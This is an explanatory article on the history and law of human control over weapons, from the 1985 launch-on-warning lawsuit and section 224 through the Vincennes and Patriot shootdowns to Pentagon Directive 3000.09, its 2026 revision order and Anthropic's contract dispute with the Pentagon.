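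Fear of computer control led Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, to sue Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger over launch on warning, with the backing of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. His complaint defined launch on warning as any procedures that could launch retaliatory missiles on an electronically generated warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. The complaint applied only to peacetime and did not cover defensive missiles. At the Ninth Circuit hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, asked only for a declaration that the practice was unconstitutional and left any injunction for later.

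Johnson made two constitutional arguments. The first was that only Congress can declare war, and a launch on a false warning would start one without its approval. The second was that the Constitution gives the President the power to wage war, and launch on warning delegated this power to a computer, removing the President's discretion. Brisson told the judges that Congress could cure the first defect by approving the policy, but not the second. The second argument turned the old rule about which human decides into a rule against a machine deciding. If the Constitution entrusts the choice to the President, he may not hand it to a computer, just as a general may not take it from him. One judge restated the theory as a fear that the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone".

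The complaint included a 1980 Senate report on the false alerts as evidence that warnings were unreliable. Officers had held 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, nearly seven a day, each after the sensors had detected a physical event or someone had reconfigured them. The number of conferences is weaker evidence than Brisson suggested, because they were the routine procedure for telling harmless signals from dangerous ones. But it does show how often a system without that human step would have had to make the distinction correctly.

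John Penrose, for the government, argued that a court should not consider launch on warning at all, even if it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's pro-slavery ruling of 1857, because military and diplomatic affairs belonged to the President and Congress. He also defended the capability. He said a missile from a submarine off the coast might hit Washington in three minutes, and perhaps in 90 seconds a year later, and the country needed a means of response that would deter such an attack. These are an advocate's figures, and they support Johnson's case as much as Weinberger's, because a President would have no time to decide on a response that had to begin within 90 seconds.

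A district court had dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the appeals court upheld the dismissal on different grounds: it found no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and noted that federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Brisson's answers had made this outcome easier. When a judge asked whether the capability existed yet, she said that it did, then that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible", and then agreed that it was still under development. Neither ruling settled whether a President may delegate a launch to a computer. The capability later became a campaign issue when George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, called in May 2000 for taking as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status", according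 to the National Security Archive (2001).

### Section 224

Congress did write a requirement for a human decision into law, but for weapons that Johnson had left out of his case. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to shoot down Soviet missiles, included plans for space-based interceptors that would strike while a missile's engines were still burning (the boost phase) or while it was releasing its warheads (the post-boost phase). Because these phases are short, there was a strong temptation to let the interceptors fire automatically. Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let such defences begin firing "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

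The section does not cover defences that attack warheads later in flight, such as the ground-based interceptors in the same programme, and it does not mention launching nuclear missiles at an enemy. Within this narrow scope it is fairly strict. "Affirmative" rules out a system that fires unless somebody objects, so a human on the loop would not be enough. Its weak point is that it does not define "an appropriate level of authority". A colonel might qualify, and the text does not clearly exclude a single decision, early in a crisis, to let the system engage whatever appears. It also does not require the person to have time or independent information.

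Section 224 also completes the change in the rule. NSC-30 had reserved the nuclear decision to the Chief Executive, whereas section 224 allows any human of suitable rank to decide. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10* mark several other missile-defence provisions as repealed, but not section 224. A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Privatized or Subscription-based Missile Defense Intercept Capabilities*, reserves decisions to target and fire missile interceptors to federal personnel. It is aimed at private contractors, so it returns to the older question of which humans decide.

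In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a rule for autonomous weapons in general, requiring designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The rule resembles section 224 more in wording than in substance. The 1987 law uses "appropriate" to describe the rank of the person who decides, and it requires a human decision before firing begins. In the Pentagon's rule the word describes how much judgment people exercise. They can exercise that judgment earlier, when they design the weapon or send it into action, and need not approve each attack. Because "appropriate" is common in official documents, its use in both texts does not show that the Pentagon worked from section 224, though a citation or a drafting record could.

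## Levels of automation and the weapons people only supervised, 1978–2012

Section 224 required a human decision before space-based interceptors could begin firing, but it did not cover the air defences that American ships and army units already had. The Army's Patriot missile battery and the Navy's Aegis, a system that links a warship's radar to its weapons, both arrived in the 1980s. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, each has an automatic mode in which the computer selects and attacks targets while operators watch and can override it. People now commonly describe such weapons as having a human "on the loop". The vocabulary comes from engineers, who used it to describe how a system worked, not to say that a human ought to be there.

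### From the closed loop to ten levels

When a pilot is part of the control loop, engineers have to model both the pilot and the aircraft to predict how it will fly. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) divides the history of this work into three fifteen-year phases, beginning in 1940. Engineers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the entire closed loop, including the operator, and finally used computers to help the operator decide or to carry out the decision. Simulator builders also used "man in the loop" to mean that a real person worked the controls during a test.

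Once computers could make some of the decisions, designers needed a way to say how much they were handing over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers could not yet build a robot that would do unfamiliar jobs on the seabed alone, and failures there were expensive, so the practical course was to give a human operator some help from a computer. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of such help. At level 1 the person makes every decision. Five of the higher levels matter most for weapons:

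- **Level 4:** the computer suggests an action, which the person is free to ignore.
- **Level 5:** the computer carries out the action if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer announces the action, and the person can stop it before it happens.
- **Level 7:** the computer acts and then tells the person what it did.
- **Level 10:** the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

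If the operator does nothing because he is asleep, confused or dead, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead. Section 224 also draws its line between these two levels.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so one system can have several levels of automation. An air-defence weapon might collect radar data by itself, offer only a tentative identification of an aircraft, leave the decision to an officer and then guide its missile without help. The model is useful for studying accidents because it separates a wrong identification from a wrong decision.

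Engineers also knew early on that supervising a machine could be a strange job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) reported that automation over the previous 15 years had created more and more positions with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

### One battery, three labels

Human Rights Watch reduced the ten levels to three when it applied this vocabulary to weapons in *Losing Humanity*. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to level 5 and below, "on the loop" to level 6, and "out of the loop" to everything higher. The match is imperfect because a gun that fires and then reports the shot is at level 7, yet an operator who learns of the first shot in time to prevent the second is still meaningfully on the loop. Human Rights Watch used the labels for all unmanned weapons, including remote-controlled drones. The Pentagon's directive of November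 2012 instead distinguished semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Any of the three labels can fit a single Patriot battery. For example, a crew that expects a large raid might switch its battery to automatic mode.

| Action | What happens in automatic mode | Human's place |
|---|---|---|
| Activating the battery | The battery attacks nothing until a person switches the mode on. | In the loop |
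| Selecting a target | The computer selects it while the crew watches and can override the choice. | On the loop |
| Firing each missile | In a dense raid, the computer may fire before anyone can react. | Out of the loop |

A general who says a battery has a human in the loop and a critic who calls it autonomous can both be right. The general may be thinking of the decision to activate it, while the critic is thinking of the individual shots.

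CNAS tries to settle such cases by asking whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person picks a target or group of targets before activating it, and autonomous if it finds its own target after a person activates it. By this test, a heat-seeking missile is semi-autonomous, although nobody guides it after launch, and a Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous, although its crew is watching throughout. Who chose the target matters for responsibility, but the test does not show whether anyone could still prevent a mistake.

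### The dispute over levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It objected mainly that the levels focus attention on the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but in practice it performs several functions at once, and only some may need a human in the loop. The board thought that developers who treated each higher level as a goal had added functions without making the whole system better able to cope with surprises.

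The board wanted designers to decide explicitly which tasks belong to the computer and which to each person, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They would then consider how that division should change during a mission and what trade-offs they were making. For example, software that produces more precise results in familiar situations may fail more easily in unfamiliar ones. This approach guides an engineer better than a level from one to ten, but it is harder to use in a law or treaty because every weapon would need its own long description.

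The board also maintained that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, is a difficult case for that claim. According to CNAS, sailors would anchor the mine to the seabed and activate it, and it would then listen for a hostile submarine and release a homing torpedo with no further human involvement. If laying the mine counts as supervising it, then no weapon has a human out of the loop.

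People also use the same labels for different arrangements. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air-power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) define a human as "in the loop" when the user has complete control to start or stop the automation, and "on the loop" when the user controls only its planning. An operator who can stop a gun that otherwise fires by itself is on the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition, but arguably in the loop by Cowen and Williams's. Two governments could therefore both promise to keep a human in the loop while permitting different weapons.

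Supporters of the labels can reply that they quickly show something important, whether the machine has to wait for a person. CNAS calls Patriot and Aegis "human-on-the-loop" systems, and even the Defense Science Board wrote of functions that might need a human in the loop. But the board was applying the phrase to a function, not to a whole system, and section 224 shows that a requirement for human control of one specified action is clear enough to put in a statute. Even when applied to a single function, the label does not describe how well informed the human is.

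### The seconds available in close-in defence

American forces began to automate air defence because large raids could overwhelm the people directing it. CNAS traces the change to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and the later threat of atomic bombers. In the late 1950s a network called SAGE began combining data from radars around the United States, plotting the path of each aircraft and showing operators which defences could reach it. The operators then ordered the attack. SAGE could later send updates to the weapons without a person relaying them.

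An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why a ship's last line of defence went further. Suppose a missile approaches 4 metres above the sea at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship's radar stands 16 metres above the water. The curve of the Earth hides the missile at first. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can see it is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres:

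4.12 × (√16 + √4) = 24.7 km

The missile covers that distance in about 82 seconds at 300 metres per second, and in about 36 seconds at 680 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound.

A close-in gun can fire effectively only at the end of this period. If it can hit a missile no more than 2 kilometres away and must destroy it at least 500 metres from the ship to keep wreckage from hitting the ship, it must do so within 1,500 metres of the missile's flight. The slower missile covers that distance in 5 seconds and the faster one in 2.2 seconds. An operator who needs 3 seconds to check a screen and approve an attack would be too late to stop the faster missile. With the slower missile, the gun would have 2 seconds left to fire. If two slower missiles arrived together, approving the attacks one after the other would take 6 seconds, a second longer than the operator has.

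The calculation still leaves some room for human judgment. A person could approve the attack when the missile first appears on the horizon, or decide even earlier that the threat is serious enough to switch the gun to automatic. But the decision then covers a situation rather than an individual shot, and its quality depends on how well the officer can predict what will fly past over the next few minutes or hours.

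Waiting to fire put ships at risk. After Iraq mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark, in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, American commanders there received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before they responded. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later pointed out that Iran could launch a Silkworm anti-ship missile from shore on a few minutes' notice and that its flight lasted only seconds. Such weapons make it hard for a navy to require human approval for every shot.

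Militaries also accepted supervision because some of these weapons operated where there was little else to hit. Almost nothing but an anti-ship missile flies at a warship just above the waves at the speed of sound. CAPTOR mines did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. By contrast, the Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for mobile launchers, but never fielded it. CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders feared attacks on the wrong targets, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. The lack of other things to hit probably did at least as much as the presence of an operator to make automatic fire tolerable. Patriot and Aegis missiles reach much farther than a close-in gun, into airspace they may share with airliners and friendly aircraft.

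### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it.

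Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it, staying inside its air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code, the radio signal that identifies an aircraft. Aegis had not identified it as a fighter, and Crowe noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to recognise types of aircraft.

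The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear made the ship heel over. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which served both military and civilian aircraft, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes:

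1. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it unknown and assumed hostile. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.
2. About three minutes later, he saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s on a separate device and announced an F-14. He had pointed the device at the airfield, and its search window did not follow the airliner, so the signal probably came from another aircraft.
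3. The ship reported an approaching F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded Joint Task Force Middle East, to which the ship belonged, and proposed to fire at 20 miles. Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. In the time available he could not verify the identification.
4. An officer stood up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.
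5. The aircraft passed the 20-mile point without answering repeated radio warnings. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it.
6. The officer coordinating tactical information began calling out that it was descending. The ship's computer had it at about 12,000 feet and climbing.
7. Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight nautical miles from the ship.

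Rogers was in the loop by any of the usual definitions, since the missiles could not launch until he acted. The check that failed was one level below him, where his adviser on air defence was supposed to evaluate the operators' reports before they reached the captain. A glance at the readout in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude rising, but he passed on the false report. He later told investigators that he had worked with these people, knew them to be reliable and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired and had less than a minute for the final decision, but the adviser still had time to read the altitude, which takes a second or two.

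Rogers was badly placed to catch the mistake. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and he had set his own screen to follow the gunboats. He also commanded "by negation", so his subordinates carried on unless he overruled them. Cowen and Williams call the equivalent relationship between people and machines management by exception. They prefer management by consent, which keeps the operator actively involved, and the Vincennes case suggests that this preference also makes sense when a commander is supervising people.

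General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, the headquarters above Less's task force, drew on a Navy medical team's work to suggest an explanation for the imaginary descent. Once the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected information that did not fit, which the team called "scenario fulfillment". Three other crew members supported his account, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently. Their agreement therefore resembles that of checkers who all read the same faulty gauge. Less's approval does too, since he relied on the identification that the ship had sent him.

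Better independent evidence was available on the USS Sides, a frigate 18 miles away, whose captain judged the same aircraft harmless. He based this on its course relative to his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and his past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims and recalled telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the airliner was flying almost straight at him but would have passed the Sides at a distance.

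The reviewers disagreed about whether the altitude error decided the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone, and Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the error probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one had left a military airfield, flown towards the ship and ignored its warnings. If Crowe was right, the crew would still have been frightened, short of time and facing an unidentified aircraft even with an accurate altitude report.

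No one accepted blame even though a human was present at every step, and securing responsibility is one of the main reasons for requiring a human decision. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by American personnel, and Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, but Crowe opposed it and the secretary of defense ordered it withdrawn. Fogarty's judgments about fault deserve some caution because he worked for Central Command, which oversaw the task force whose ship had fired. The altitude finding is much more secure because it comes from the tapes, and people aboard the Sides also saw the aircraft climbing.

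CNAS blames the overloaded crew and argues that better automation for combining data might have prevented the shootdown. This fits the inquiry's findings better than Kania's explanation does. Crowe likewise wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Neither proposal implies that Aegis should have decided by itself whether to fire. Its radar could not show an aircraft's size, and a computer programmed to fire at any unidentified plane that approached and ignored warnings would probably have shot down Flight 655 too.

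### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In 2003, during the war in Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in two fatal attacks on friendly forces after the system misclassified friendly aircraft as threats. The crews had only seconds to question the classification and failed to correct it. Kania attributes both incidents to "naïve trust in the system" and to inadequately prepared operators. The Defense Science Board also linked friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure that come with more autonomous weapons.

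In terms of the four stages, the Vincennes computer acquired its information correctly and people analysed it wrongly. In the Patriot case, the computer made the error of analysis, and no one checked its classification against other evidence before firing. To do so, a crew needs to know what kinds of mistake the software makes and have another source of information, such as contact with a headquarters that knows where friendly aircraft are flying. Without these, an operator can do little more than confirm the computer's classification.

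A threatening classification also discourages the crew from checking it. If a target 30 kilometres away is a missile travelling at 750 metres per second, it will arrive in 40 seconds, and the battery has to launch well before then. If the operators pause to investigate, they and the people they are protecting may die. They are therefore under the most pressure to accept the computer's classification when an error could kill a friendly pilot.

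This makes Kania's diagnosis of naive trust hard to confirm from the outcome alone. A crew that trusts the computer completely and a crew that doubts it but has no time or means to check will both let the missile launch. Experiments on automation bias can distinguish these cases more clearly than a wartime accident can. Kania's summary of the Patriot incidents is also brief, and it appears alongside an account of the Vincennes that conflicts with the ship's data tapes.

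Training operators simply to trust the computer more, or less, would correct one of the two failures while encouraging the other, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe its computer and the Patriot crews to doubt theirs. CNAS notes that crews can quickly return Patriot to human control, which it considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area. A commander can do this before any target appears, while there is still time to ask who else is flying. But switching to manual fire does not correct a misclassification on the screen, so the crew still needs something other than the computer to check it against.

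## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, 2012–2026

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, allows American forces to build and use weapons that choose and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in its policy, procedures or glossary, though many people believe the directive requires it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does use the phrase, in a pledge that covers only nuclear weapons.

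The Pentagon issued the directive on 21 November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a new edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The central standard in both editions is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition replaces the term "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". It also sets up a working group to help senior officials review weapons, and applies the ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 to AI in weapons.

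### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let operators stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

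The July 2026 Just Security commentary *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which it would have to forbid if it required a human in the loop.

The computer in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator picks, time the shot and guide the missile. Missiles that find their target after launch, such as the AMRAAM, also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in ways that make the seeker likely to detect only the chosen targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

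An operator can also select targets with very little judgment. Suppose a targeting program lists 50 vehicles and an officer approves the list in a minute, or 1.2 seconds per vehicle. The missiles that destroy them are semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. The program itself probably falls outside the directive, which covers only weapons. The officer must still act with appropriate care and obey the law of war, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not set a minimum time or require any particular evidence.

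Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous sometimes depends more on how a military chooses to use it than on what it can do. The defence company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". In 2023 the company's chief executive said that the operator had to make the final decision on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. The directive forbids commanders in the field to use or modify such weapons as autonomous weapons without the required approval, but a software setting and an officer's obedience may be all that keeps them semi-autonomous.

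### What the standard requires

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon is used. Before development begins, reviewing officials must verify that the design allows people to exercise that judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so a decision made while planning an attack can count as human judgment.

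The directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must train operators and certify that they can exercise appropriate judgment.

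The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and to look for behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. They must check that software changes have not weakened important safety features, and someone must keep watching for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more tests.

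These duties address several weaknesses of the older air defences. The controls have to make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the computer, and training has to cover the limits of the automation. But the directive does not explicitly require an independent source for checking a target's identity, which the Patriot crews in 2003 needed. It also faces a conventional-weapons version of the always/never dilemma, and accepts some risk of attacks on the wrong targets. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

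### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are made available for operational use. The main exemptions cover only operator-supervised weapons that target equipment, not people, to defend staffed bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks.

| Example | Classification | Senior approval |
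|---|---|---|
| A missile sent against a tank formation that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship while sailors supervise | Operator-supervised | Not needed |
| A supervised gun that selects and shoots people approaching a base | Operator-supervised | Needed |
| A device that picks out enemy vehicles and stalls their engines with radio waves | Autonomous, non-lethal | Not needed |
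| A munition that searches an area for any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Needed |

The directive excludes some systems, including mines and autonomous cyber capabilities. The review would therefore not apply to a weapon like the CAPTOR seabed mine, even though it chose its own targets, or to software that attacked computer networks by itself.

### A loitering munition under review

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and according to Just Security it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. An American programme to build a munition that searches for an hour and attacks any air-defence radar of a certain type would go through six stages.

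1. **Classification.** A type of radar is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous. No exemption fits, because the munition goes looking for targets and destroys them with explosives. The programme's service can ask the working group for advice if the answer is unclear.
2. **Approval for development.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design allows appropriate judgment, keeps to the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
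3. **Testing.** The enemy in a realistic test might switch its radars off or set up decoys.
4. **Approval for fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The three officials now look for demonstrated results: operators who can use the munition with appropriate judgment, software that engineers can correct quickly, and a way of monitoring changes that might cause failures. Lawyers must also have completed a full review.
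5. **Use.** A commander decides where and when to send the munition, taking into account what else is in the area and following the law of war and the rules of engagement.
6. **Modification.** If engineers later teach the munition to attack tanks, and this takes it outside what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

Nobody has to look at a radar before the munition hits it. Giving an operator a video link and a veto would make the munition operator-supervised, but it would still need both approvals because it is not defensive. If the operator had to select each radar, the munition would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review, provided it had no autonomous mode. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a human in the loop, since doing so avoids two rounds of review, but the directive does not require it.

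Any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review and approval "in cases of urgent military need". A programme that receives a waiver must still meet the standard of human judgment, the testing requirements and the law of war, but the senior officials no longer check whether it does. The directive does not define urgent need or require the department to publish its waivers and approvals.

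### Judgment before launch

Campaigners at the United Nations for a stricter standard, meaningful human control, have a fair complaint that the word "appropriate" is vague. Two reviewers could disagree about whether an hour is too long for the same munition to search, and the directive would not settle the matter. The directive is also executive policy, so officials can replace it without Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, approved the 2023 edition, and a successor can approve another. Only Congress can repeal section 224, which requires a human decision in some missile defences.

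The best reply to critics is that people can exercise good judgment before a weapon is launched. Engineers can limit what it will attack, officers can write restrictive rules of engagement, and a commander can spend an afternoon finding out what is in the area. That may involve more thought than a Patriot crew could give a target in a few seconds. A rule requiring an operator to approve every shot could satisfy critics on paper but leave the operator with nothing useful to do.

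This reply is weaker the faster the commander's information goes out of date. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, or how to hold the commander responsible if the drones attack unlawfully.

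If each tank can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, after 20 minutes it may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the area is four times as large, and the commander who checked the original position for civilians knows little about most of it. To address this problem, the directive requires limits on time and area, but it lets commanders and reviewers set them.

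Human judgment before launch therefore seems adequate for a short attack where there is little else to hit, such as on the open sea, but much less so for a long search over roads and villages.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by December. The 2023 edition is the latest known text, although the department may have changed its policy without announcing it.

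The department had done much the same with its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the department approved in April but did not release. The document contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and progress by adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". But it warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

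A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". Assurances like this are probably one reason people think the directive requires a human in the loop. The official was describing current practice, whereas the directive governs what the department may build and use. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the Patriot battery, which selects its own targets in automatic mode, unless the official did not count the Patriot's software as AI.

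The directive's text does not rule out fully autonomous offensive weapons, since three officials can approve one. A Just Security commentary reads the directive as meaning that the United States does not currently authorize any such weapon. That may be true in practice, and the commentary found no reports to the contrary.

The commentary recommends that the Pentagon keep its definitions and make them more precise. It first proposes clarifying how tightly bounded a specific target group must be, to cover cases like the scattered tanks. It also raises the question of how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive's definitions concern individual weapons, but a commander may soon rely on a network in which one program finds a target, another proposes an attack and a third assigns a drone. In June the Pentagon announced that it was building a network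 of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and promised to keep human judgment at the centre. The drone is semi-autonomous if a person approves the proposed target, however much of the reasoning the software did.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands are headquarters that direct forces from several services in a region or for a particular task. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component.

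MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command is not expected for another year. Hegseth's memorandum gives an office for unmanned systems until 1 October 2027 to establish a path to it, under the name Project Agincourt. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the President can create the command himself, but that the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included a similar command, with more limited purchasing powers, in section 917 of its defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027.

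Project Agincourt's more immediate effect is to speed up the supply of weapons that the directive governs. The office is to try out a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. The Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. A programme with "autonomous" in its name may not produce a weapon that selects its own targets. If it does, the directive's reviews apply however the military buys the weapon, because the directive's definition of fielding expressly includes weapons that come from prototyping. The published plans do not change those reviews, but they will put pressure on the people who conduct them, and the reviews can be waived in cases of urgent need.

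### Anthropic's contract terms

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted a stricter limit than the directive's. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company held that humans should make the final decision to use force.

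Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions than the two in the petition. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that weapons developers are a large part of the department's supply chain. Both men's organisations have an interest in how the restrictions are described, though a court filing is usually more careful than a television interview.

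The difference between the two sides' terms matters because the directive is policy, not a statute. Under a contract for all lawful uses, the Pentagon could put Claude in an autonomous weapon if the senior officials approved, and could later relax the directive. Anthropic's restriction would have required a human decision regardless of what the deputy secretary approved. But it would also have given a private supplier a say in how the armed forces fight. Civilian custody of the bomb once gave the Atomic Energy Commission similar practical power over the generals, but Congress had created the commission.

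When talks failed, Hegseth directed the department on 27 February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label can exclude a company from defence contracts and normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The department made the designation under two statutes, and courts have reached different results on them.

The statute at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked Anthropic's designation under it in March, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief in the other case. In August she struck down the designation and made the injunction permanent, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Formosa Deportiva's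 repost under an ABC News headline, quotes her finding that officials had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

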